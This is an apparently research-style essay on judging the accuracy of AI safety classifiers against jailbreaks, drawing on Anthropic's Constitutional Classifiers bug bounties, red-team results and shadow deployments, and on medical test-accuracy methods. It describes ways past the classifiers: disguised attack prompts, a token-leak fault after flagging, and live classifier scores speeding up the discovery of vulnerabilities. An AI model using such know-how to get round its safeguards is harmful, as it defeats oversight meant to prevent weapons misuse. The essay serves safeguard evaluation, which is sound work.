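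Researchers can also get different results from the same benchmark. Astroware reports an F1 of 70.8 for WildGuard on ToxicChat, while Suleymanov and colleagues report 53, using only 270 examples, chosen to balance the classes. Their study also focused on judging responses, whereas Astroware classified prompts.

Benchmarks also usually contain a much higher proportion of harmful prompts than live traffic does, so precision measured on them does not apply to live traffic. The smaller HaloGuard model had an average precision of 91.8% on the seven English benchmarks. With the same average sensitivity and false-positive rate, only about 2% of its flags would be correct if 1 prompt in 1,000 were harmful. Its false-positive rate might well be lower in practice, but even at 0.5%, about 15% of its flags would be correct.

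## Human attackers and live traffic as evidence

A fixed benchmark cannot adapt to the classifier, and its mix of prompts rarely matches the mix in live traffic. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has also tested classifiers against paid human attackers and on live conversations. It built them to stop Claude from helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and trained them mainly on generated text.

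Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe the first version in *Constitutional Classifiers*. They wrote a "constitution", a list of forbidden and permitted subjects, and had a language model without safety training write questions and answers about those subjects. They then translated, reworded and disguised these examples to produce more. An input classifier checks each user's message. An output classifier checks Claude's response as Claude writes it, so the system can cut the response off partway.

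### Attack attempts left out of training

For an automated test, the researchers disguised each of ten questions about chemical weapons in many ways. They built 5,681 of these attempts with methods they had not used on the training data. Claude 3.5 Sonnet blocked 14% of held-out attempts by itself and over 95% with the classifiers. It is unclear exactly how many attempts these percentages are based on, since MediaPost attributes the result to 10,000 generated prompts.

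The researchers dropped any attempt that failed to get a harmful answer from a model without safety training. This filter is sensible because blocking an attempt that would never have worked shouldn't count in a classifier's favor. But the researchers used language models to judge which answers were harmful, so the filter may also have removed some of the hardest cases, as in the filtered tests described earlier.

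The held-out attempts were also less novel for the output classifier than for the input classifier, because the new disguises changed the questions and the output classifier reads only the answers. Those answers may have looked much like the ones in its training data. The output classifier did better on the held-out attempts than on the others. Sharma and colleagues suspect that some disguises made Claude's answers worse, which made them look more suspicious.

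The 5,681 attempts all come from the same ten questions, so they are not independent, and the margin of error of about half a percentage point around 95%, which assumes independence, does not apply. A classifier could get the same score and still be weak on other questions.

The system also has to block a response before the user sees harmful text. In a separate check on 10,000 responses, it blocked 96.7%, but in 117 of the blocked cases a model classified the text already shown to the user as harmful. Counting those cases as failures raises the failure rate from 3.3% to about 4.5%.

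### Did the test data help to set the thresholds?

Sharma and colleagues tried many pairs of thresholds for the two classifiers and kept the pair that caught the most attempts in "our jailbreaking dataset". They limited false positives on WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, and on OR-Bench, a test of over-refusal. They describe no separate set of attack attempts for this step, so they may have used the held-out attempts both to choose the thresholds and to test them.

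Tuning the two thresholds on the held-out attempts probably has only a small direct effect, since two numbers cannot fit thousands of attempts very closely. The balance between the thresholds is a bigger concern. If those attempts were unusually easy for the output classifier to catch, tuning on them would favour relying on that classifier, even though this might work poorly against other attacks.

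Reusing a test can also inflate the final score, as it may have done for HaloGuard. Sharma and colleagues recommend building an evaluation set for "hill climbing", or improving a system step by step against the same test, and revising the constitution when the results show weaknesses.

### Paying people to break the prototype

The researchers also ran a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders to find flaws. They invited 405 people, about 183 of whom actively participated. They offered up to $15,000 for a single method that would get Claude to answer ten forbidden questions. They estimate that participants spent 4,720 hours on the task, with a 90% interval of 3,242 to 7,417.

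None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions, even though an answer needed only half the detail that a model without safety training would give in order to count. Nine reports contained answers to more than six. Four reports contained an answer to the hardest question, and more than 30 contained an answer to the easiest.

This is good evidence that a universal method was hard to find, but it sets only a loose limit on how many attackers could find one. If every active participant had the same independent chance of success, no successes among 183 people would be consistent with a chance of up to 1.6%, or about 160 of every 10,000 similar attackers. Real attackers could also have more skill, time or motivation. But most participants could resubmit after learning which of their answers had passed, and few real attackers would get such reliable feedback.

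A successful attack is more conclusive, because one verified success proves that the classifier can fail. It doesn't show how often the classifier misses harmful requests in ordinary use, because attackers look for the cases it gets wrong. Their requests are an even less representative sample than the severe cases in a case-control study, and they probably make the classifier's sensitivity look too low rather than too high.

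Even the share of attempts that a system blocks is hard to interpret. In a random sample of the bounty queries, only about 16% got a sufficiently detailed harmful answer from a model without safety training. The figure was about 14% for the ordinary model, 2% with an input classifier and 0.5% with both classifiers. So 99.5% of attempts failed against the full system, but about 84% would have failed even without safety training or classifiers.

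### Errors in the grading

A language model graded the bounty answers against checklists that other models had written. To make each checklist, the researchers collected answers from a model without safety training and had a model extract the important points from them. The grades serve as a reference standard, but they also contain errors.

Sharma and colleagues concluded that many high-scoring answers would have been much less useful to an attacker than their scores indicated, because the checklists gave credit for general technical information. Such errors make the classifiers look weaker than they are. But a useful answer that differed from the model's own answers could score too low, which would hide a real failure. Checking only the highest-scoring reports would reveal inflated scores but miss useful answers that scored too low.

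One report did appear to contain answers to all ten questions. The researchers traced it to a software fault that let users see up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged a response. The classifier was right to flag these responses, so a test of the classifier alone would have scored them as correct.

### Robustness and usability came from different systems

The prototype in the bug bounty refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which made it impractical. The researchers then built less restrictive versions, but human attackers did not target them.

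| Version | Test against attacks | Effect on live traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype | bug bounty | refused about 44% |
| Improved version for the same kinds of weapon | queries saved from the bug bounty | about 1.7% false positives |
| Improved version for chemical weapons only | automated attempts | refused 0.38 points more than Claude alone |

The improved version, which covered the same kinds of weapon, let through fewer of the saved queries than the prototype did. But people had written those queries to get past the prototype, and they would have tried other approaches against the new version.

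The 0.38-point increase comes from 5,000 randomly sampled conversations, so it amounts to 19 extra refusals. Given sampling error, the true increase could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.6 points. This test is cleaner than the one on attack attempts in one respect, because the researchers had set the false-positive limits on other data.

An average over all traffic, such as the 0.38-point figure, can also hide much higher block rates for some users, such as a chemistry company. Among WildChat conversations about chemistry, the classifiers blocked an extra 3.4% that Claude had not refused. They wrongly flagged 1.5% of chemistry questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test, and 26% of those from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

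### A second generation, with more attackers

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested one system against human attackers and on live traffic. A linear probe reads Claude's internal activations during every exchange and sends suspicious exchanges to a larger classifier. The system then combines the probe's score with the classifier's.

The researchers compared this production version with three others. They counted a "high-risk vulnerability" when an attack obtained answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, again at half the detail of an unprotected model's answers. The intervals below assume that discoveries are independent.

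| System | Vulnerabilities | Queries | Rate per thousand queries | 95% interval | Live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 0.010–0.032 | 0.073% |
| Single classifier reading whole exchanges | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.001–0.032 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.003–0.021 | 0.036% |
| Production version | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.0001–0.028 | 0.050% |

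Red teamers, who deliberately try to break a system to test it, spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the production version and found vulnerabilities at the lowest rate. But that rate is based on a single discovery, which is weak evidence of an improvement. At the previous generation's rate, participants sending 198,000 queries would find at most one vulnerability about 12% of the time. At the rate of the two classifiers in sequence, they would do so almost half the time.

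The discovery rate also depends on how people work. Someone who sends thousands of nearly identical queries lowers the rate per query without making the classifier better. For the last two systems, Anthropic also replaced four of the eight questions, gave participants sample questions with checklists, and shifted rewards towards attacks that worked on more questions. Better guidance could raise the discovery rate, and lower rewards for partial success could reduce it.

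The conclusion can depend on who the attackers are and what access they have. For the system with two classifiers in sequence, no bounty participant found an attack that answered every question in as much detail as an unprotected model. Experts outside the programme found universal attacks on that system, but they needed automated tools and considerable effort. Anthropic gave government red teams in the United States and Britain its internal documentation and live classifier scores, and found that the scores helped them discover vulnerabilities faster.

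Saved attacks are still useful for comparing classifiers quickly. Cunningham and colleagues tested on about 7,000 exchanges from red teamers whose work had never entered the training data, so both the attackers and their texts were new to the classifiers. But when they combined pairs of classifiers, they chose the weights that minimised successful attacks on that same test set. Equal weights did almost as well for the probe and the larger classifier, so choosing the weights this way probably inflated that pair's result very little.

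Cunningham and colleagues warn other developers that relying only on synthetic benchmarks can lead to overfitting on a limited set of cases, and they recommend regular human red teaming.

### What a flag rate can establish

From 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, Cunningham and colleagues ran the production version in shadow deployment, where it processed live traffic and recorded its decisions without acting on them. It flagged 0.05% of queries.

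This is strong evidence about false positives. Even if all 500 flags were mistakes, the system would wrongly flag only about 1 harmless query in 2,000. More generally, if f is the flag rate and p the share of queries that are truly harmful, then

false-positive rate ≤ f / (1 − p).

Calculating this limit requires no labeled queries when harm is rare. The sample is also as representative as possible of that month's traffic.

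But the flag rate reveals almost nothing about missed harm. The following invented cases all have 500 flags per million queries.

| Truly harmful queries | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95 | 5 | 405 | 95% |
| 100 | 10 | 90 | 490 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 450 | 550 | 50 | 45% |

A filter that flagged queries at random could also have a flag rate of 0.05%. An operator needs outside information to estimate or bound sensitivity. For example, if 0.1% of queries were known to be harmful, a system with this flag rate could catch at most half of them. Without such information, people have to read some of the unflagged queries and apply the correction for unequal review described earlier.

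Flag rates are also hard to compare. Cunningham and colleagues contrast their 0.05% with the first paper's 0.38%, which is almost eight times higher, but the two figures measure different things. The earlier one counts extra refusals per conversation, for a system that covered only chemical weapons, while the later one counts flagged queries. The researchers' own version of the previous-generation system refused 0.073% of live traffic, and two of the newer systems refused less than the production version.

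A flag rate can differ greatly depending on whether it is counted per exchange or per session. If each exchange has an independent 0.05% chance of a flag, about 5% of sessions with 100 exchanges will contain at least one. Anthropic reported that the safeguards on Claude Fable 5, a model it launched in June 2026, triggered in under 5% of sessions on average. Those safeguards also cover more subjects, including cybersecurity, so the two figures would not measure the same thing even if they used the same unit.

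### OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard is a pair of openly available models that label text according to whatever written policy the operator supplies. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) gives results on labelled test sets, but none from live traffic or from attackers trying to make the models mislabel text.

On an internal test, the larger model scored 46.3% and the smaller one 43.6%. OpenAI gave the models several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if it matched the reference labels for every policy, so these scores understate the models' accuracy on individual policies. With five policies, a model that was independently right 86% of the time on each would score about 47%. GPT-5-thinking, a much larger general model, scored 43.2%. OpenAI does not explain how it produced the reference labels, so it is unclear whether they could share errors with the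 models.

The two models had F1 scores of 79.3% and 79.9% on ToxicChat, but an operator would also need to know their false-positive rates, which F1 alone doesn't determine. An F1 of about 80% could mean a sensitivity of 70% and a precision of 93%, or the reverse. Because about 7% of ToxicChat's prompts are toxic, the false-positive rate would be 0.4% in the first case and 3% in the second.

OpenAI notes that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still do better than these models. It also says it uses smaller, faster classifiers to select what its internal version of the model examines. Anthropic's production system is similar, and its probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage. Harm that the first stage misses never reaches the second, so if each stage catches 90% of the harmful cases it receives, the whole system catches 81%.

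### Safeguard results from late 2026

Anthropic's more recent publications give some figures on sensitivity and false positives, but most are of limited use. In August 2026, *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* announced a retrained classifier that had cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85%. A fallback occurs when the classifier flags a request and a less capable model answers it. Anthropic had deliberately launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, so many of the flags that disappeared must have been false alarms. Anthropic also verified that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content, but published no sensitivity figure. If the old version flagged 1,000 requests, 50 of them harmful, and the new one flags 150, the new one could be catching all 50 or hardly any.

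A very high sensitivity can also apply to only one kind of attack. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reports that a new classifier blocked one known technique in over 99% of cases. This is useful evidence that the repair worked, but the classifier's sensitivity to other techniques could be much lower.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, reports several tests of its cybersecurity classifiers. On a set of harmful examples, the classifiers' sensitivity "fully saturates" the test, so the test can no longer show whether one version is better than another. Anthropic does not say where the examples came from.

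Anthropic used real traffic for requests to find software vulnerabilities, but its monitoring probes selected the exchanges and a language model labelled them. Harmful exchanges that the probes missed could not enter the sample. If the blocking classifiers tend to miss the same exchanges, the measured block rate is too high. This is a form of verification bias in which a related detector, rather than the classifier being tested, determines which exchanges are labelled.

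Another test used a general mixture of cybersecurity traffic from two earlier models. A language model picked out the purely defensive sessions, and the share of these that the classifiers blocked served as an estimate of the false positive rate. Fable 5.1 blocked significantly less of this work than Fable 5, though more than two other recent Claude models. For a security company, this comparison is more relevant than a flag rate across all users, provided the labelling model can distinguish defence from attack.

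Anthropic also had a language model attack Fable 5.1 in simulated computer environments, where a program checked whether the attack had achieved its goal. Such checks avoid some of the errors of a written checklist, because a plausible but useless answer fails them. Fable 5.1 was about as robust as Fable 5, but the attacker was a model, so this test could not show what a skilled person would try.

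Human testers at Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours on Fable 5.1 and reported 11 possible failures. Anthropic reviewed them and judged that its policy permitted every response. In four sessions, however, the testers produced a working exploit with help from a weaker model, which Anthropic says supplied the critical steps. Whether these sessions count as failures depends on whether the target condition is a forbidden response or a harmful result. Reviewing only apparent failures can improve the classifier's record but not worsen it, as in discrepant analysis.

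*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest recent sensitivity figure, using a different method that asks Claude to assess the safety of each conversation after it responds. On Fable 5, this flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier rated potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false-positive rate of 1%.

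These percentages measure agreement with another model. If the stronger classifier flags 1 conversation in 1,000, it will agree with only about 7% of the self-assessment flags. Some of the others may be real misuse that it missed. Zhang and colleagues report that since June, self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had not identified.

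## A study that could show real-world validity

None of Anthropic's published figures measures the share of harm in live traffic that a classifier catches, with people rather than another model deciding what is harmful. An operator could measure this on its own traffic. *QUADAS-3* (Whiting, Tomlinson and colleagues, 2026) asks reviewers of accuracy studies to describe an ideal trial of the test and then judge real studies against it. For a safety classifier, the ideal trial would take a random sample of the traffic it will screen, have people label every exchange, and compare their labels with the classifier's output. This is difficult mainly because harm is rare.

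### Fixing the question and the classifier

The operator first has to write down which users and which language model the classifier will serve, and what counts as harm. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) had seven openly available models answer about 6,000 prompts, producing 41,944 prompt-response pairs. About half of the prompts were labeled "malicious" in their source datasets, but only 3.7% of the responses were harmful. The prompt and response labels agreed on 50.5% of the pairs.

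Part of that gap arises because two of the four source datasets defined "malicious" as an attempted prompt injection. But most of the disagreement came from malicious prompts that got safe responses. The share of harmful responses also varied by model, from 1.5% for Qwen 2.5 14B to 6.2% for Gemma 3 27B. An operator who wants to prevent harmful responses should therefore label responses from the model that the classifier will protect.

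When the classifier blocks a prompt, there is no response to label. In shadow deployment, every prompt gets a response, but harmful responses reach users. The operator can instead have the model respond to blocked prompts in a closed system, without sending the responses to users.

The operator also has to fix the classifier's version, instructions and threshold before anyone sees a label. Pavlou and colleagues warn that choosing a threshold after seeing the results tends to make a test look better than it is, especially in small studies. With 60 harmful cases, a slightly lower threshold that happens to catch three more raises the measured sensitivity by five percentage points.

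### How many harmful cases are enough

Medical researchers rarely have a complete list of eligible patients to sample at random, so they often recruit every eligible patient who arrives during a set period. This at least stops them from choosing which eligible patients to include. Operators can sample at random when their logs provide a complete list of cases.

Let m be the classifier's true miss rate. The probability that it catches all of n independent harmful cases is (1 − m)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on m after a perfect result is the value that makes this probability 5%:

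(1 − m)ⁿ = 0.05, so m ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Drug-safety researchers use the same "rule of three" for side effects that never occurred in a trial, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that it also works for subgroups of patients.

To show that a classifier misses at most 5% of harmful cases, an operator needs to test it on about 60 of them, and it must catch them all. If 1 exchange in 10,000 is harmful, finding 60 takes about 600,000 randomly sampled exchanges. The unaided annotators in Schroeder and colleagues' experiment needed 54 seconds per excerpt. At that speed, reading every exchange once would take 9,000 hours. A large AI company could afford that. But showing that the classifier meets the 5% limit separately for each of five equally common kinds of harm would take about 3 million exchanges.

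Sixty cases are enough only if the classifier misses none of them, and a good classifier can easily miss one. The table gives the exact number of cases needed for a 5% limit when the operator allows for some misses.

| Misses allowed | Harmful cases needed | Chance of passing, true miss rate 2% | Chance of passing, true miss rate 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 30% | 55% |
| 1 | 93 | 44% | 76% |
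| 2 | 124 | 55% | 87% |
| 4 | 181 | 70% | 96% |

The operator has to choose the number of cases in advance, because adding cases until a classifier passes will let some classifiers pass that should fail.

A count of zero misses also depends on how well the reviewers looked. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thorough the researchers' methods were before relying on a report that a drug had no side effects. If both the classifier and the reviewers miss a disguised request, it won't be counted among the 60 cases.

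### Variants of the same request

The rule of three assumes independent cases, and variants of one request are not independent. A classifier that catches one version of a question about burglary will probably catch most of the others. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies a standard correction from survey research to this problem. If a test has n items, with k variants of each original request (or "seed") and a correlation ρ between the results for variants of the same seed, then

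effective sample size = n / [1 + (k − 1) × ρ].

Suppose a test has 1,000 variants, 50 from each of 20 seeds, and results for variants of the same seed have a correlation of 0.5. Dividing 1,000 by 1 + 49 × 0.5, or 25.5, shows that the test carries about as much information as 39 independent items. If the classifier caught all 1,000 variants, the upper limit on its miss rate would be about 7.7%, rather than the 0.3% that 1,000 independent items would give. Increasing the number of variants to 10,000 with the same 20 seeds would only raise the equivalent number of independent items to about 40.

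Real test sets can be even more repetitive. *KinyaMed* (2026) describes one with 17,942 rows built from nine sentences. Its developers count distinct sentences instead of rows, and their checks reject any part of the test with too few distinct sentences.

The correction also matters for the 5,681 attack attempts in Anthropic's first automated test, which all came from ten questions. Even if the correlation between attempts on the same question were only 0.1, the full set would provide about as much information as 98 independent attempts. The margin of error around a 95% block rate would then be about four percentage points instead of half a point.

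Developers seldom know the correlation, and *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) cites simulations in which pilot studies were usually too small to estimate it well enough to plan the main trial. Statistical methods that allow for clustering also tend to give margins of error that are too narrow when there are few clusters. *GYROval* (2026) cites a usual minimum of about 50 clusters. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) recommends treating the number of independent units as the main measure of sample size, which is 20 for the test with 1,000 variants.

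The study also has to make clear what it counts. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 reported a harmful response to 4 of 328 prompts, which gives a rate of 1.2% with an interval from 0.3% to 3.1%. But the company sampled five responses to each prompt and did not report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* points out that nobody can work out from these figures how often a user would get a harmful response.

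Live traffic has clusters too, because one person whose request keeps failing can send hundreds of versions of it. An operator should group exchanges by account when calculating margins of error and report how many accounts the harmful cases came from.

### Looking where misses are likely

Reading 600,000 exchanges to find 60 harmful ones is wasteful, so the operator can label a larger share of the exchanges that are likely to be harmful. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) does this for posts on a content platform, using a risk score only to choose which posts to label, not to decide the labels. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) uses the same idea to check classifiers with few labels.

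The operator can use the classifier's own score to choose exchanges for review, but this will miss harmful exchanges that the classifier scores as entirely safe. To find those, the operator needs a second detector that works differently, such as one trained by another company on different data, or one that uses the account's history instead of the text.

The next table gives an invented example with 10 million exchanges, 1,000 of them harmful. The classifier catches 800, so its true sensitivity is 80%.

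| Group | Exchanges | Labelled | Found harmful | Estimated harmful in group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the classifier | 5,000 | 1,000 | 160 | 800 |
| Not flagged, but near the threshold or picked out by the second detector | 20,000 | 4,000 | 30 | 150 |
| All others | 9,975,000 | 20,000 | 0 | 0 |

Each labelled exchange in the first two groups represents five exchanges in the traffic, and each one in the last group represents about 500. Weighting the results accordingly, as in the Begg and Greenes correction, gives a sensitivity of 800/950, or 84%.

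That is close to the truth, but the operator cannot be sure of it. By the rule of three, up to 0.015% of the last group could be harmful, which would add almost 1,500 misses and lower sensitivity to 33%. To show that the last group contains no more than 50 harmful exchanges, reviewers would have to read about 600,000 exchanges from that group and find no harmful ones. The simple random sample required the same number.

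Oversampling is therefore much better at showing that a classifier is poor than at showing that it is good. The 30 misses in the second group show that sensitivity is below about 90%, and finding them took only 5,000 labels across both groups. But even labeling everything in the second group would not show that the rest of the traffic contains no misses.

An operator who can't read 600,000 exchanges can instead assume that the second detector picks out the same share of the harmful exchanges the classifier missed as of those it caught. Suppose the second detector picks out 60% of the harmful exchanges the classifier caught, and 120 of the 150 misses in the second group. If those 120 are 60% of all misses, there are about 200 misses in total, and the estimated sensitivity is 80%. But two detectors often miss the same exchanges. The second detector would then pick out fewer than 60% of the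 misses, and the true sensitivity would be lower. A report should give both the estimate that relies on this assumption and the much wider range that does not.

### Labelling the sample

The reviewers should train on examples outside the sample, then apply the written policy. They should not know the classifier's verdict or which group an exchange came from, because anyone who knows that a second detector picked out an exchange will read it with suspicion. The operator therefore has to mix the groups before review.

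Two careful people can still apply a policy differently. Mishra and colleagues had two annotators label the same 1,050 pairs, and they agreed on 93%. But one marked 161 pairs as harmful and the other 103, and these figures imply that they had only 93 in common. If the first annotator was right every time, the second found 58% of the harmful pairs. If the second was right every time, the first found 90% of them and wrongly marked 68 harmless pairs as harmful. Overall agreement was high mainly because both considered most of the pairs harmless. A validation study should therefore report agreement on the harmful cases separately and have a third person, or the policy's owner, settle disagreements.

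The reviewers should not be the people who labelled the training data. *Critical appraisal of studies of diagnostic test accuracy* describes a contest to build algorithms that find breast cancer in microscope slides of lymph nodes. The algorithms were trained on 270 slides and tested on 129 others from the same two hospitals. The best one had an area under the curve of 0.994, compared with 0.966 for a pathologist who spent 30 hours on the test slides. Expert pathologists had labelled the obvious cancers by eye, and the other slides were labelled using a laboratory stain. Any mistakes the experts made would have been in both the training and test labels, which would have given the algorithms an advantage over the pathologist.

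Some exchanges will remain unclear even to the policy's owner. Mishra and colleagues dropped the 56 pairs for which their labelling model gave no clear answer. Those pairs were a tiny share of their data, but dropping unclear cases could matter more in a study with few harmful ones. Suppose reviewers find 100 clearly harmful exchanges, of which the classifier flags 85, and 40 unclear ones, of which it flags 16. Sensitivity is 85% if the operator leaves out the unclear exchanges and 72% if all of them count as harmful. Depending on which of the 40 are harmful, it could be from 69% to 87%. The operator should report the counts for clear and unclear cases in separate columns, so that readers can decide how to treat the unclear ones.

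### Questions to ask of a published figure

Most readers will be judging someone else's study. QUADAS-2 is the 2011 checklist for assessing bias in diagnostic accuracy studies, and each of its four domains has a counterpart in a classifier report.

| QUADAS-2 domain | Questions for a classifier report |
|---|---|
| Patient selection | Are the exchanges a random or consecutive sample of the traffic that the classifier will screen? Did anyone remove the unclear ones? |
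| Index test | Did the developer fix the version and threshold before seeing any labels? Could the classifier have trained on these items or on variants of them? |
| Reference standard | Who decided what was harmful, and under which policy? Did they know the classifier's verdict? Did the same people or model label the training data? |
| Flow and timing | Did flagged and unflagged exchanges have known chances of getting a label, and did they get it in the same way? Does the analysis include every labelled exchange, with the right weight? Did the policy change in the meantime? |

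A random held-out split of generated data can do well on the second domain, because the developer may have fixed the threshold in advance, and on the fourth, because every item has a label. The split fails on patient selection and usually on the reference standard.

The University of Bristol now recommends QUADAS-3, which appeared in February 2026. Its domains are participants, index test, target condition and analysis. Reviewers now assess each accuracy estimate instead of the whole study, which is the more useful change for classifiers. Anthropic's shadow deployment, for example, provides strong evidence about false positives and almost none about sensitivity, so a single grade would be misleading. A version for artificial intelligence, QUADAS-AI, has been in development since 2021, but *Appraising Artificial Intelligence Studies in Dental and Maxillofacial Imaging* (Kachmar, Mikhlin and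 colleagues, 2026) found no final version as of 30 September 2026.

Kachmar and colleagues also distinguish reporting guidelines from tools for assessing bias, which readers often confuse. A reporting guideline such as STARD-AI lists what a report should disclose, but a developer can disclose all of it and still have run a badly designed test. A tool such as QUADAS helps readers judge whether the design could have distorted the result.

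Disclosure would still help. The STARD-AI guideline, which Sounderajah and colleagues published in 2025, has 40 items, 14 of them new. The protocol for *AUDIT-AI*, a study of software that detects machine-written text, comes with a paraphrase of the list, so researchers are already using the guideline for text classifiers. One new item covers whether the condition is distributed in the test data as it is among the people the test is meant for. Another covers how an external dataset differs from the training data, which matters because scores often fall on external data. Kachmar and colleagues cite a review in which 70 of 86 radiology algorithms did worse on external data.

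STARD-AI also has an item for the severity of the condition in the sample. The *AUDIT-AI* protocol marks this item as not applicable, which is reasonable when the condition is authorship. A safety classifier's developer could complete it with severity levels like those Yin and colleagues used.

### Are real cases too rare, private or dangerous?

For many operators, harmful cases are too rare to show that the classifier misses at most 5% of them. If 1 in 10,000 exchanges is harmful, a company with 100,000 exchanges a month would see about ten harmful ones. It could settle for showing that the classifier misses at most 20%, which would take about 150,000 exchanges to find about 15 harmful cases, all of which the classifier must catch. Several companies with similar products and policies could also pool their results, provided they use the same classifier at the same threshold.

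A traffic study is not feasible for the worst harms. If 1 exchange in 100 million concerned building a biological weapon, a 5% limit would require 6 billion exchanges. Instead, specialists can write realistic requests without access to the classifier, and the operator can run them through the whole system. This is a case-control study, and its result applies to requests like those the specialists thought of. Together with attacks by paid red teamers, it may be the best available evidence, but sensitivity to real attempts remains unknown.

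Privacy restricts who can read the exchanges, but the study can largely work within that limit. Reviewers can work inside the operator's systems, on text without names or account details, and the operator can publish the counts alone. Researchers following STARD-AI should state any restrictions on sharing their data, which they can do without releasing the text. It is a bigger problem if some customers don't allow anyone to read their conversations, because the results then apply only to the remaining customers. The operator should report what share of traffic is missing.

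Requests usually contain much less dangerous information than answers, so labelling data for a prompt classifier is safer than for a response classifier. For a response classifier, reviewers have to read the answers, but the study needs only one or two hundred harmful ones. General reviewers can read everything first and pass difficult technical material to a few specialists in a secure setting. The specialists should also read a random sample of what the general reviewers labelled harmless.

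### When attackers change the traffic

A more serious objection is that attackers can adapt after the study ends, which would make its sensitivity estimate outdated. Fixed tests, including model-generated ones, have the same weakness, but a traffic study includes new attacks each time the operator repeats it.

The operator should keep the old labelled exchanges and run the current classifier on both the old and the new sample. If sensitivity has fallen only on the new sample, the traffic has probably changed, but if it has fallen on both, the likely cause is an update to the classifier. The labelling can also drift, and *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* calls for ongoing checks against human judgement where language models do the labelling. Human reviewers can relabel some old exchanges, mixed in with the new ones, to show whether their standards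 have changed.

Small repeated studies detect only large changes. Two samples with 60 harmful cases each would usually detect a rise in the miss rate from 5% to 25%, but usually fail to detect a rise from 5% to 10%. Between studies, the operator has to rely on faster but less representative evidence, such as new attacks from red teamers.

### What generated tests are good for

A developer can generate examples for every rule in a policy, including rules that nobody breaks in a typical month of traffic. These examples can expose rules that the classifier does not enforce at all, even if their mix does not match real use. For example, Llama Guard 4's F1 score of 5.3 on generated examples based on the European Union's AI Act shows that the classifier barely covers that subject, even if its performance on real exchanges would be somewhat different. People should check a few examples for each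 rule, because a low score can also mean that the generated examples don't fit the rule.

Generated tests are also useful for comparing versions of a classifier. Developers can run the same fixed set after every update and read only the items on which the verdict changed. Rechecking only a classifier's apparent errors is not legitimate, but reading only the changed verdicts is, because an item that gets the same verdict from both versions doesn't affect the difference between their scores, whatever its true label. If reviewers confirm that the new version misses 40 harmful items the old one caught and catches 10 the old one missed, it catches 30 fewer on this set. Developers should not train on the set or keep adjusting the classifier to improve its score there.

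A generated test can rule out a classifier before anyone runs a study of live traffic. The test needs to be favourable to the classifier, with openly harmful requests from many different seeds and labels that people have confirmed. If a classifier misses 10 of 50 such requests, the 95% interval for its miss rate on them starts at 10%. An operator who can tolerate at most 5% in live traffic can reject it, because many live requests will be harder to recognise. The same reasoning applies to false alarms on everyday harmless messages, but not on borderline ones.
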